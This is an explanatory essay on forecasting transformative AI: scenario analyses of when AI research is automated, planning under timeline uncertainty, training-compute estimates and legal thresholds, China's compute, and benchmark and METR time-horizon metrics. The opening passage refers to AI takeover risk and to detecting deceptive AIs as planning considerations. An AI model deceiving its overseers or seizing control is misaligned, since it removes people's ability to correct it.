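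A researcher who finds a better way to detect deceptive AIs is mainly aiming at takeover impact. Someone who makes it harder for a small group to stage a coup with AI's help is aiming at trajectory impact. Many projects do some of both, but the distinction matters because preventing a takeover is worth less if a dictatorship follows, which the usual argument leaves out.

MacAskill and Taylor compare three dates for the full automation of AI research, which is close to the milestone that Lifland and colleagues call the Superhuman AI Researcher. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies reaches this milestone first. AI then improves very fast, mainly through better software. Most governments and industries have hardly adopted it, and no binding international agreement covers it. The AI safety community is fairly rich from its investments in AI companies, but has no time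 to spend most of the money well.

By 2035, society has had almost a decade to get used to AI. The United States is still more likely to lead, but China might be ahead, and so might a government project or a company few people have heard of today. By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead. MacAskill and Taylor also expect AI to improve more slowly after automation in the later scenarios, because if each improvement is difficult and expensive, automation arrives later and progress after it is slower too.

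To estimate the value of the future in each scenario, they assume that nearly all of it depends on reaching a "near-best" future. This requires getting past four obstacles in turn. Fewer than 20 people must not end up controlling almost all of the world's resources. There must be no other catastrophe, such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic. Enough people with good enough values must have power. Finally, those people must not adopt bad values too hastily or fail to strike bargains with people who want something else. Each author estimated the probability of clearing each obstacle, given success with the earlier ones and no AI takeover:

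| Probability, in percent | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76 | 80 | 75 | 80.1 | 86.5 | 80.1 |
| No other catastrophe | 97 | 96 | 95 | 98.5 | 97 | 95.5 |
| Good enough values in power | 57 | 65 | 55 | 16 | 19.5 | 13.7 |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50 | 55 | 40 | 34.5 | 41.6 | 40.1 |
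| All four multiplied | 21 | 27 | 16 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 4.2 |

(For 2045, MacAskill and Taylor print 14 and 4.3 percent in the last row. Taylor's four estimates actually multiply to 15.7 percent, which makes 2035 worth about 75 percent more than 2045 on Taylor's numbers. The note has 93 percent.)

Taylor and MacAskill both rate 2035 highest. By Taylor's estimates, the future is worth about 30 percent more if AI research is automated in 2035 than if it is automated in 2027. By MacAskill's, it is worth about 55 percent more. They summarise the difference as 30 to 50 percent. Suppose a team could reduce the probability of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario. To do as much good in the 2027 scenario, it would have to reduce the probability by 1.3 to 1.5 points if the two dates are equally likely, or by 2.6 to 3 points if it thinks 2035 is twice as likely.

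Whether anyone can meet that condition depends on what they have to offer. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers can if they start immediately, and think they should focus on the earlier scenarios. They are less convinced about funders, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully without time to start organisations or train people. A later date also gives the money time to grow. The effective altruism community, which has funded much of the work on AI risk, has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, according to the note. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six. By then, funders might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers that are about as capable as people and still under human control.

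A foundation and the researchers it supports could accept the same forecast and still plan for different years. The gap between their plans has probably grown since January, when the end of 2027 was nearly two years away. That date is now about a year away, and a team funded by a grant made today may have barely formed by then.

For people who want to improve the future after a takeover has been avoided, the note tentatively recommends planning for a 2045 arrival. Humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has longer to prepare, so improvements to the world afterwards are more likely to matter. But MacAskill and Taylor don't know whether such improvements get easier or harder with time. People will understand the problems better in 2045, but the AI safety community, which currently has friends and members inside the leading companies, would probably lose much of that influence if governments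 or Chinese companies came to dominate the field by then.

These conclusions rest on very rough numbers. MacAskill and Taylor call several of them "illegible guesses" and admit that they could easily have reached a different ranking on a different day. Almost all of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the third and fourth rows of the table, about people's values and how well they reflect on them. If those two rows were the same in both scenarios, 2035 would be worth only 4 percent more by Taylor's estimates and 6 percent more by MacAskill's, and the usual argument for early arrival would be almost unaffected. MacAskill said he felt particularly unconfident about the fourth row. Someone who doesn't think that nearly all value lies in near-best futures has no reason to use the table at all. Even without the table, a planner has to ask how good the world would be after a success, and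 the answer may depend on the date.

### What a median hides

Planners have to act without knowing whether 2027 or 2035 is closer to the truth. In his Forethought essay of March 2026, Toby Ord considers how to plan under that uncertainty. He divided Kokotajlo's published forecast for TED-AI, which had a median of 2030, by American presidential term. The forecast gave a 28 percent chance of arrival during the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35 percent during the next term, 13 percent during the one after that, and 24 percent in January 2037 or later.

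The median falls in the next presidential term, but there was a 65 percent chance that the AI would arrive in some other term. It was almost as likely to arrive after January 2037 as under the current president. A plan built around 2030 could therefore be unfinished when the AI arrived, or depend on officials and companies that had lost their importance years before. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier, so these percentages are out of date, but the median of any forecast this broad would not show how likely other dates are.

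Ord argues that if transformative AI arrived in 2028, the president, the leading companies and the main technologies would probably be the same as today, but that the world could be very different by 2035. A financial crash might have wiped out today's leading companies, unemployment might be above 10 percent, and China might have invaded Taiwan, which makes most of the West's advanced chips. American export controls could have backfired, because China would have had 13 years to build its own chip industry. People who had warned about AI might have lost credibility after years of their warnings not coming true. Ord concludes that anyone who takes late arrival seriously should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in power now, and should spend less time following news about which company is ahead.

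He also shows that slow projects lose less value than people often think. Planning, selling, writing and publishing a book, and then finding readers for it, takes about five years. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so he expects a book to keep about 80 percent of its value. It would be worth writing if it was otherwise at least 1.25 times as valuable as the best quick alternative. With a median of 2030, as Kokotajlo had in March, the book would keep only about half its value and would need to be twice as valuable as the alternative. These figures slightly overstate the book's value, because they include the full value of a book that finds its readers just before transformative AI arrives, when it would have very little time to influence anyone.

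Early work is also more valuable because it is neglected, and in some cases this outweighs the risk of finishing too late. Overall, Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

One person can't do everything, so Ord applies this to the combined efforts of everyone working on the problem, as an investor would to a portfolio. Governments, universities and civil society do too little about early arrival, when the world would be least prepared, and he wants them to hedge against it. He suspects the people already working on AI risk have gone past hedging and are betting on early arrival, though he isn't sure, because nobody knows everything they are doing. In a later interview with Wiblin, Ord said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months but still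 wanted people to build institutions and treaties that might take many years.

Delaney agrees that people should specialise even if they share the same forecast, with staff at AI companies and officials in key government posts concentrating on very early arrival, and people still at school on later dates. As a rule of thumb for the whole field, Delaney suggests planning for the 30th percentile, the date by which there is a 30 percent chance that AGI will have arrived. In the distribution Ord used, that date is around the start of 2029, a year or more before the median.

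Part of the reason for favoring plans for early arrival is that switching from an early plan to a late one is easier than the reverse. If AGI turns out to be further away than expected, a team that was preparing for 2028 has time to change its plans and will have learned something. A team that was preparing for 2045 may have only a half-built institution if AGI comes in 2028. But Delaney also notes that some work, such as building a movement, has to happen in sequence, and more people or money at the end can't make up for the missing years. If everyone waits to start this work until late arrival looks certain, some of the best plans for late arrival will no longer be possible.

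### Would better dates change much?

A portfolio that covers both early and late arrival doesn't need much adjustment each time a forecast moves by a year, which raises the question of whether forecasting the date deserves so much effort. In *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (2022), Miles Brundage argued that people were probably putting in too much. Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI at the time and had contributed to forecasts himself, thought that timeline research had been most useful in showing that AGI this century was a serious possibility. He thought another survey or a slightly better model was unlikely to persuade people who still doubted this.

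Brundage also thought that the most important actions were the same for any plausible date. Developers should get better at assessing risks and coordinating with each other, competent people should join companies and governments, and legislators should start on serious regulation. In decision theory terms, he was saying that the value of information about the date is close to zero for most choices. He had some evidence from his own work. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were confident, correctly, that AI would get much better at generating text and images, but this didn't help them prepare much. They still had to analyse each system when it appeared, and some of its risks were impossible to anticipate.

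Brundage made an exception for extreme cases, such as AGI in one year compared with AGI in a hundred, and invited readers to send him realistic examples in which a smaller difference would change policy. Carl Shulman, who studies AI and catastrophic risk, replied that some projects, such as funding a leading AI company, could use up all the money available. If such a project is worthwhile only when AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of that doubles the amount worth spending on it. Brundage answered that if he rewrote the essay, he would probably include this as a prominent counterexample. Another commenter pointed out that timelines also affect work unrelated to AI. If a technology takes 30 years to have its effect and the median date for AGI is 20 years away, the technology loses more than half of its importance.

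The copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong begins with the words "I no longer stand by this post", but the person who reposted the essay seems to have written them, so they are not evidence that Brundage changed his mind. The copy is a link post containing only parts of the essay, and the original on the Effective Altruism Forum has no such note. The copy also has a second note, apparently by the same person, withdrawing support for a report by "Ajeya". This is presumably Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, which Brundage's text doesn't mention by name.

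A few weeks after Brundage, John Wentworth made a narrower claim in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022). He thought that the priorities of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, hardly depend on when AGI arrives. One commenter warned against applying this to all strategy, because people in policy do use timelines to set priorities. When Wentworth asked for examples, another reader pointed him to Shulman's comments. Wentworth answered that choices such as buying up chip companies seemed to depend on the date only if AGI was less than about five years away.

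That exception may have looked minor in 2022, but it now covers much of the dispute. Several of the forecasters discussed above expect AI research to be automated in less than five years, while the median expert in the LEAP survey puts AGI decades away. Some people now hold views close to Brundage's extreme cases and think there is only about a year left. His argument was strongest when people were debating whether AGI would take 15 years or 30.

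Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, made a more combative version of the case in *Enough about AI timelines* (2025). Elmore thinks that if every new forecast changes someone's plan, the plan is too fragile and they should find a better one. Some people had given up projects that would peak in 2029, then spent months looking for something faster, which was usually worse. They treated the median forecast as a deadline after which nothing would count, and forgot that a project can do some good before it peaks. Elmore proposes an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced models, which would make sense whether progress was fast or slow.

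One reader agreed that people plan too much around a median year but strongly disagreed that they already know enough. The reader argued that most people, including many who will make the important decisions, have not spent years reading about AI, and that evidence-based forecasts have helped persuade some of them, including people in governments. Elmore replied that forecasts tend to cause panic or quibbles about the numbers, and that elites will listen once the public is worried.

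That part of the argument is about persuasion, and forecasts could persuade people even if they were useless for planning. But planning a pause depends on the date more than Elmore allows. Starting one this year instead of in five years matters a great deal if dangerous systems would otherwise arrive in between, and much less if they are thirty years away. The date also matters for Brundage's list, which gives a government good reasons to start on every item. A government that can't afford them all needs at least a rough idea of the date to decide how much to spend on each and which to finish first.

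### What a perfect date leaves out

A planner who learned that a company would fully automate AI research in July 2030 still wouldn't know which company would do it, in which country, how fast AI would improve afterwards, who would be using it by then, or whether anyone would be ready. In the scenarios of MacAskill and Taylor, the date matters largely because it is a clue to these other things.

Taylor's estimate of the risk of extreme power concentration shows that an arrival date can be a poor clue to the size of a risk. The estimate depends on whether a country gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for it to dominate all the others. In the 2027 scenario, Taylor gives the United States an 85 percent chance of such a lead and China 10 percent. If China has the lead, the chance that a handful of people end up with nearly everything is about 50 percent. If the United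 States has it, the chance is 22 percent, mostly because of the risk of a coup. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24 percent. In the 2035 scenario, China's chance of the lead rises to 30 percent and America's falls to 55 percent, while the risk of an American coup drops to 10 percent. The total risk is then 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.10, or about 20 percent.

Eight more years therefore change the risk by only about 3 percentage points before rounding, because the benefit of a slower, better-prepared transition nearly offsets the greater chance of Chinese dominance. In the 2027 scenario, learning that China would have the lead instead of the United States would raise the risk from 22 to 50 percent. Someone who disagrees with Taylor about China would get different figures, but the date still couldn't replace a forecast of who will lead.

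Planners can just as easily confuse the arrival date with how fast AI improves afterwards. Taylor expects fewer coups if automation comes in 2035, partly because AI would probably improve more slowly after that, giving institutions more warning. If it improved as fast as in the 2027 scenario, much of that benefit would disappear. Wider use of AI might help officials make better decisions, but propaganda might also make it harder for the public to agree on anything, and more people would have access to AI that could help them make a biological weapon. MacAskill and Taylor only weakly expect the benefits to outweigh the harms.

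A later date also gives governments more time to prepare, but they may not use it. A ministry that learned AGI was coming in 2035 but didn't start preparing until 2034 would have about as much time as one that started today and expected AGI at the end of 2027.

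## Training compute

Outsiders can rarely see how close a company is to automating its own research, but they can photograph its data centres and estimate how much arithmetic went into its models. This amount of arithmetic is a model's *training compute*. The unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. (FLOP per second is the speed of a chip, a different quantity with a confusingly similar name.)

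### Counting the operations

If a developer publishes a language model's size and the amount of text it learned from, anyone can estimate its training compute:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers by the six operations gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in Epoch AI's list of large models.

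A second method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the training run and the *utilization*, the share of top speed that the chips reach in practice. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, 16,000 of them would need about 69 days to train a model like Llama 3.1-405B. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

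Many developers publish none of these figures. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, since models trained with more compute usually score higher. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do much of their computation after the user asks a question. By mid-2025 it had found 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and 22 more that might have been.

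### From money to a forecast

Forecasters like compute because it depends on things companies have to buy. Sarma and colleagues think compute trends help predict AI progress for this reason, though they want independent researchers to stress-test the models built on them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that spending on the largest training run had been growing about threefold a year. Cheaper computing and longer runs added another factor of about 1.5, so training compute grew 4.6-fold a year. If that continued, the largest training cluster would cost $200 billion in 2030.

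Forecasters can also use physical limits to catch their own mistakes. Epoch AI calculated how much electricity its first three scenarios would require in 2030, found the total unreasonably high in two of them, and reduced the spending they assumed. A survey respondent's date for AGI would be hard to check in a similar way.

The forecast is useful to people who plan power supplies. In a newsletter, Epoch AI calculated that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts if trends continued, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. Power lines and power stations take years to build, so an estimate of future demand can change what a utility starts building now. But a utility has to power chips that answer customers' questions as well as those that train models, so it needs a forecast for all of a region's data centres, not only for training. The trend could also break, and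 Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers the most credible causes to be a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research.

### How biological anchors produced a date

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" is the best-known attempt to forecast the arrival of transformative AI from training compute. Nobody knew how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, so Cotra used biology for comparison. Her lowest anchor was the computation a human brain does while growing up, and her highest was all the computation that nervous systems did during evolution. For several anchors in between, she assumed a neural network roughly as powerful as the brain and estimated how much compute it would take to train. She then projected algorithmic progress, the price of compute and the most that anyone would spend,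 and from these estimated the probability that a developer could afford enough compute by each year. The median was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved her personal median to about 2040.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy built on the same model. Davidson kept the same distribution for how much compute AGI would need, but allowed for greater spending, for AI that speeds up AI research, and for developers running huge numbers of copies. These changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

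That estimate is also the weak point, because forecasters can count the supply of compute but have to guess the requirement. Davidson's best guess was that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much compute, adjusted for better algorithms, as one that could do a fifth of them. He thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. If adjusted compute grew tenfold every two years, an increase in that range would take between 2 and 16 years. Cotra has since turned to a different target, the self-sufficient AI population.

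### Thresholds in law

A regulator can use a compute threshold without knowing how much compute AGI needs. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act (ai-act-law.eu) presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Such a model is classified as having systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

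California and New York set their compute thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more compute than that and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

Both lines will soon have many models above them. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected the number of notable models that would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP:

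| Scenario | By the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

These figures leave out obscure models and count a model and its later versions as one entry. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, are counted once. A regulator that treats each version separately will have more to examine.

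The European threshold is under more pressure because it is lower. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and giving developers a procedure to rebut the presumption. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, even though tens of models were about to cross the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

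### Compute as a measure of national standing

Governments also use compute to judge which country is ahead. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, compared Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and inferred that four buildings there could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment. From Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the three buildings that were running held about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

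Analysts compare different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak speed by an H100's. A 910C counts as about 0.76 H100s, which gives Horinger the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is 7 percent of Colossus 2, with a range of about 3 to 12 percent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

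Other measures make China look stronger or weaker. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. That would put China at 4 percent of the American level if each country used only its own company's chips. But *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts, or 43 percent of the 56 gigawatts in the United States. Those figures include ordinary servers as well as AI chips. Someone arguing for or against export controls could pick whichever figure supported their case.

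All three comparisons also leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026; roughly, "China gets around US sanctions through the cloud") reported in October, citing the *South China Morning Post*, that foreign cloud services would give China the equivalent of a million H100s this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million H100s is about twelve Horingers, or nearly one Colossus 2.

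In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs US export controls, issued an opinion that its rules didn't cover computing power provided through the cloud, according to a law firm's alert, Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that couldn't buy a chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia. The bureau narrowed this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or a few other places. Data centres that already provide it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,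 Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has just under 16,000 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s, in one data centre or across several that work as a unit. Running for a year at 40 percent utilization, that many H100s would perform a little under 10²⁵ operations, close to the European threshold for a single model. The American limit could therefore affect companies far smaller than the leading laboratories.

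The rule makes the October forecast of 2.8 million doubtful, since the outcome now depends on how many licences the bureau grants. Sales policy matters as much. Since January 2026 the bureau has reviewed exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues against such sales on the grounds that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. A forecast of China's compute is partly a forecast of American decisions, so an official making those decisions needs a forecast for each option.

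A country's total compute is a good guide to how many large models it can train and run, but a poorer guide to how good its best models are. Everlyn and colleagues, for example, place China at the global frontier in models despite its shortage of chips.

### What the count leaves out

The most important factor that training compute omits is *algorithmic efficiency*. Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Davidson accounts for this with *effective compute*, which multiplies the number of physical operations by the quality of the software, so that one FLOP with 2025 algorithms might be worth ten with 2020 algorithms. In 2023 he estimated that algorithmic efficiency was doubling roughly every year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP would take an eighth as much three years later.

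After *pretraining*, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, developers train it with reinforcement learning. They give the model problems, let it make many attempts and reinforce the ones that work. The formula above covers only pretraining. California's law explicitly counts reinforcement learning, and the European threshold applies to cumulative training compute, which includes it. But an outsider who knows only a model's size and pretraining data can't tell how many attempts it made during reinforcement learning.

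Running a model also takes compute, about two operations per parameter for each token, which is a third of the compute needed to train on that token. Llama 3.1-405B would therefore use more compute in service than in training once it had processed about 47 trillion tokens. Users can often get better results by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. Someone looking for a way into a bank's computers could use a hundred times more compute on the search, and the model's training compute would stay the same.

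*Distillation* lets a developer train a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs, giving it some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating the training that produced them. The smaller model's training compute total doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger one.

### A fixed threshold as efficiency improves

Suppose a dangerous capability initially takes 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the requirement halves every year. Developers train 20 models a year above 10²⁵ FLOP, 40 above half that amount, 10 above twice that amount, and so on. To keep the example simple, every model with enough compute has the capability. The legal threshold stays at 10²⁵ FLOP.

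| Year | FLOP needed | Dangerous models | Dangerous models above the threshold | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 80 | 20 | 25% |

At first the threshold is too strict, since 15 of the 20 models above it are harmless. Two years later it is exactly right, and two years after that it misses three quarters of the dangerous models. Greater spending wouldn't change these shares. If developers trained four times as many models at every level, the threshold would catch 80 of the 320 dangerous models in the last year, still 25 percent.

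Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would reduce the regulator's work to two models a year, but it would catch only 40 percent of the dangerous models at the start and 2.5 percent by year 4. The growing number of large models is a reason to raise the threshold, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, and mentions both algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, but it doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it. That depends on the purpose of the law. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and to keep track of those, the Commission should raise the threshold as they grow. If the aim is to find every model that could help someone make a pathogen, the Commission should lower the threshold as algorithms improve, regardless of how capable other models have become.

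### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept all of this, because they need compute only to help a regulator decide which models to examine, not to measure danger. A threshold is easy to apply. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, so the regulator can learn about a model before anyone has tested it. Most small companies and university groups use far less compute than the threshold and can ignore it. Outsiders' estimates may be off by a factor of two, but the developer knows the actual figure, and the law can require the developer to report it.

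This defence is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. If the regulator examines one and finds nothing wrong, the result is some paperwork and delay, which the rebuttal procedure Bengio supported would reduce. The defence also works for entirely new capabilities, because they will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute.

The filter works much less well for models below the threshold, since nobody examines them. In the example, regulators have two years between the first dangerous model and the first one that escapes the filter. More generally, this period is the number of halvings needed to bring the required compute down to the threshold, multiplied by the time each halving takes. At the nine-month pace that Second Thoughts cited in 2023, the period in the example would be 18 months. That may be enough to study a new danger and prepare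 for it, if the regulator starts at once, but the filter can't keep the capability under supervision for long.

The AI Act partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is below 10²⁵ FLOP. To use that power well, the Commission needs criteria that don't depend on compute. In February 2026, an internal note listed the review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and work on the systemic-risk criteria among the items to set aside, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). If those are the criteria for designating smaller models, the Commission was postponing the work most needed to supplement the compute threshold.

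## Benchmark scores and task length

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, these included models that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had assumed they took much more compute. They fall below the compute thresholds in the California and New York laws. Anyone who wants to know what such models can do has to test them. A forecast based on tests can predict the score on one test, an index that combines many, or the length of task that an AI can finish.

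### A score on one test

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. It is a convenient forecast target because anyone can check whether a model had passed 90 percent by a given date. It can also test the exact skill that matters to a decision. A bank that wants a model to read contracts can test it on contracts, and a developer worried about cyberattacks can see whether its model breaks into a simulated network.

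Benchmarks don't stay useful for long. The newsletter Understanding AI tracks scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. GPT-2 scored 32.4 percent, not much better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. GPT-3 reached 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 had 86.4 percent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 got 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting their scores. MMLU has reached *benchmark saturation*, meaning that top models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often reach saturation within two years of release.

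The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, was about 5 percent at its launch in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version 14 months later, in September 2026, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A forecast of the score would have been very useful in 2025, but the score now has almost no room to rise.

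Mathematics still has unsolved problems. In October OpenAI released manuscripts with new mathematical results from an internal model, and a model that had found none of those results could still have scored 97.6 percent. Research also involves work that a test with an answer key doesn't measure. For example, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

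### How an index combines tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe a way to keep measuring after each test has saturated. They assume that every model has a single capability and every test has a single difficulty, on the same scale, much as chess players and chess puzzles can both have ratings. Each test also has a slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the relationship is an S-curve:

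Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent. This invented example has two tests, with difficulties of 130 and 150 and a slope of 0.1:

| Model's capability | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 12% |
| 150 | 88% | 50% |
| 170 | 98% | 88% |
| 190 | 99.8% | 98% |

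In practice only the scores are known, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests. One that scored 50 percent on the easier test has a capability of 130, and one that scored 88 percent on the harder test has 170. The index needs a supply of hard tests to distinguish between strong models. In the last two rows, going from 170 to 190 adds less than two points on the easier test, which could be noise, but ten on the harder one.

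The first version combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Epoch AI now publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch AI later reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, but it rose faster over the past year, by about 20 points from the roughly 154 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Epoch AI had already found that progress sped up by about 90 percent in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

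The points have no natural unit. A rise of 14 doesn't mean that a model can do 14 percent more of anything, and nobody knows which index score would correspond to replacing an accountant. The index is better at showing changes in the pace of progress. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling of that pace within two or three months. They also estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, regulators in the earlier example of a fixed legal threshold would have about nine months, instead of two years, before the first dangerous model fell below the threshold.

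### How METR fits a time horizon

Hours of work are easier to understand than index points. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of experience to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. An AI agent tries each task six times, and METR fits an S-curve to its success rate as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

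Suppose that the odds of success halve every time the task doubles in length, and that they are even at eight hours:

| Time the task takes a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 2 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 32 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This agent has a 50 percent horizon of eight hours and an 80 percent horizon of two hours. A 99 percent success rate would require odds of 99 to 1, which would put the horizon at just under five minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because estimating one would require many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

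The eight hours are how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The agent also may not have an even chance on every eight-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

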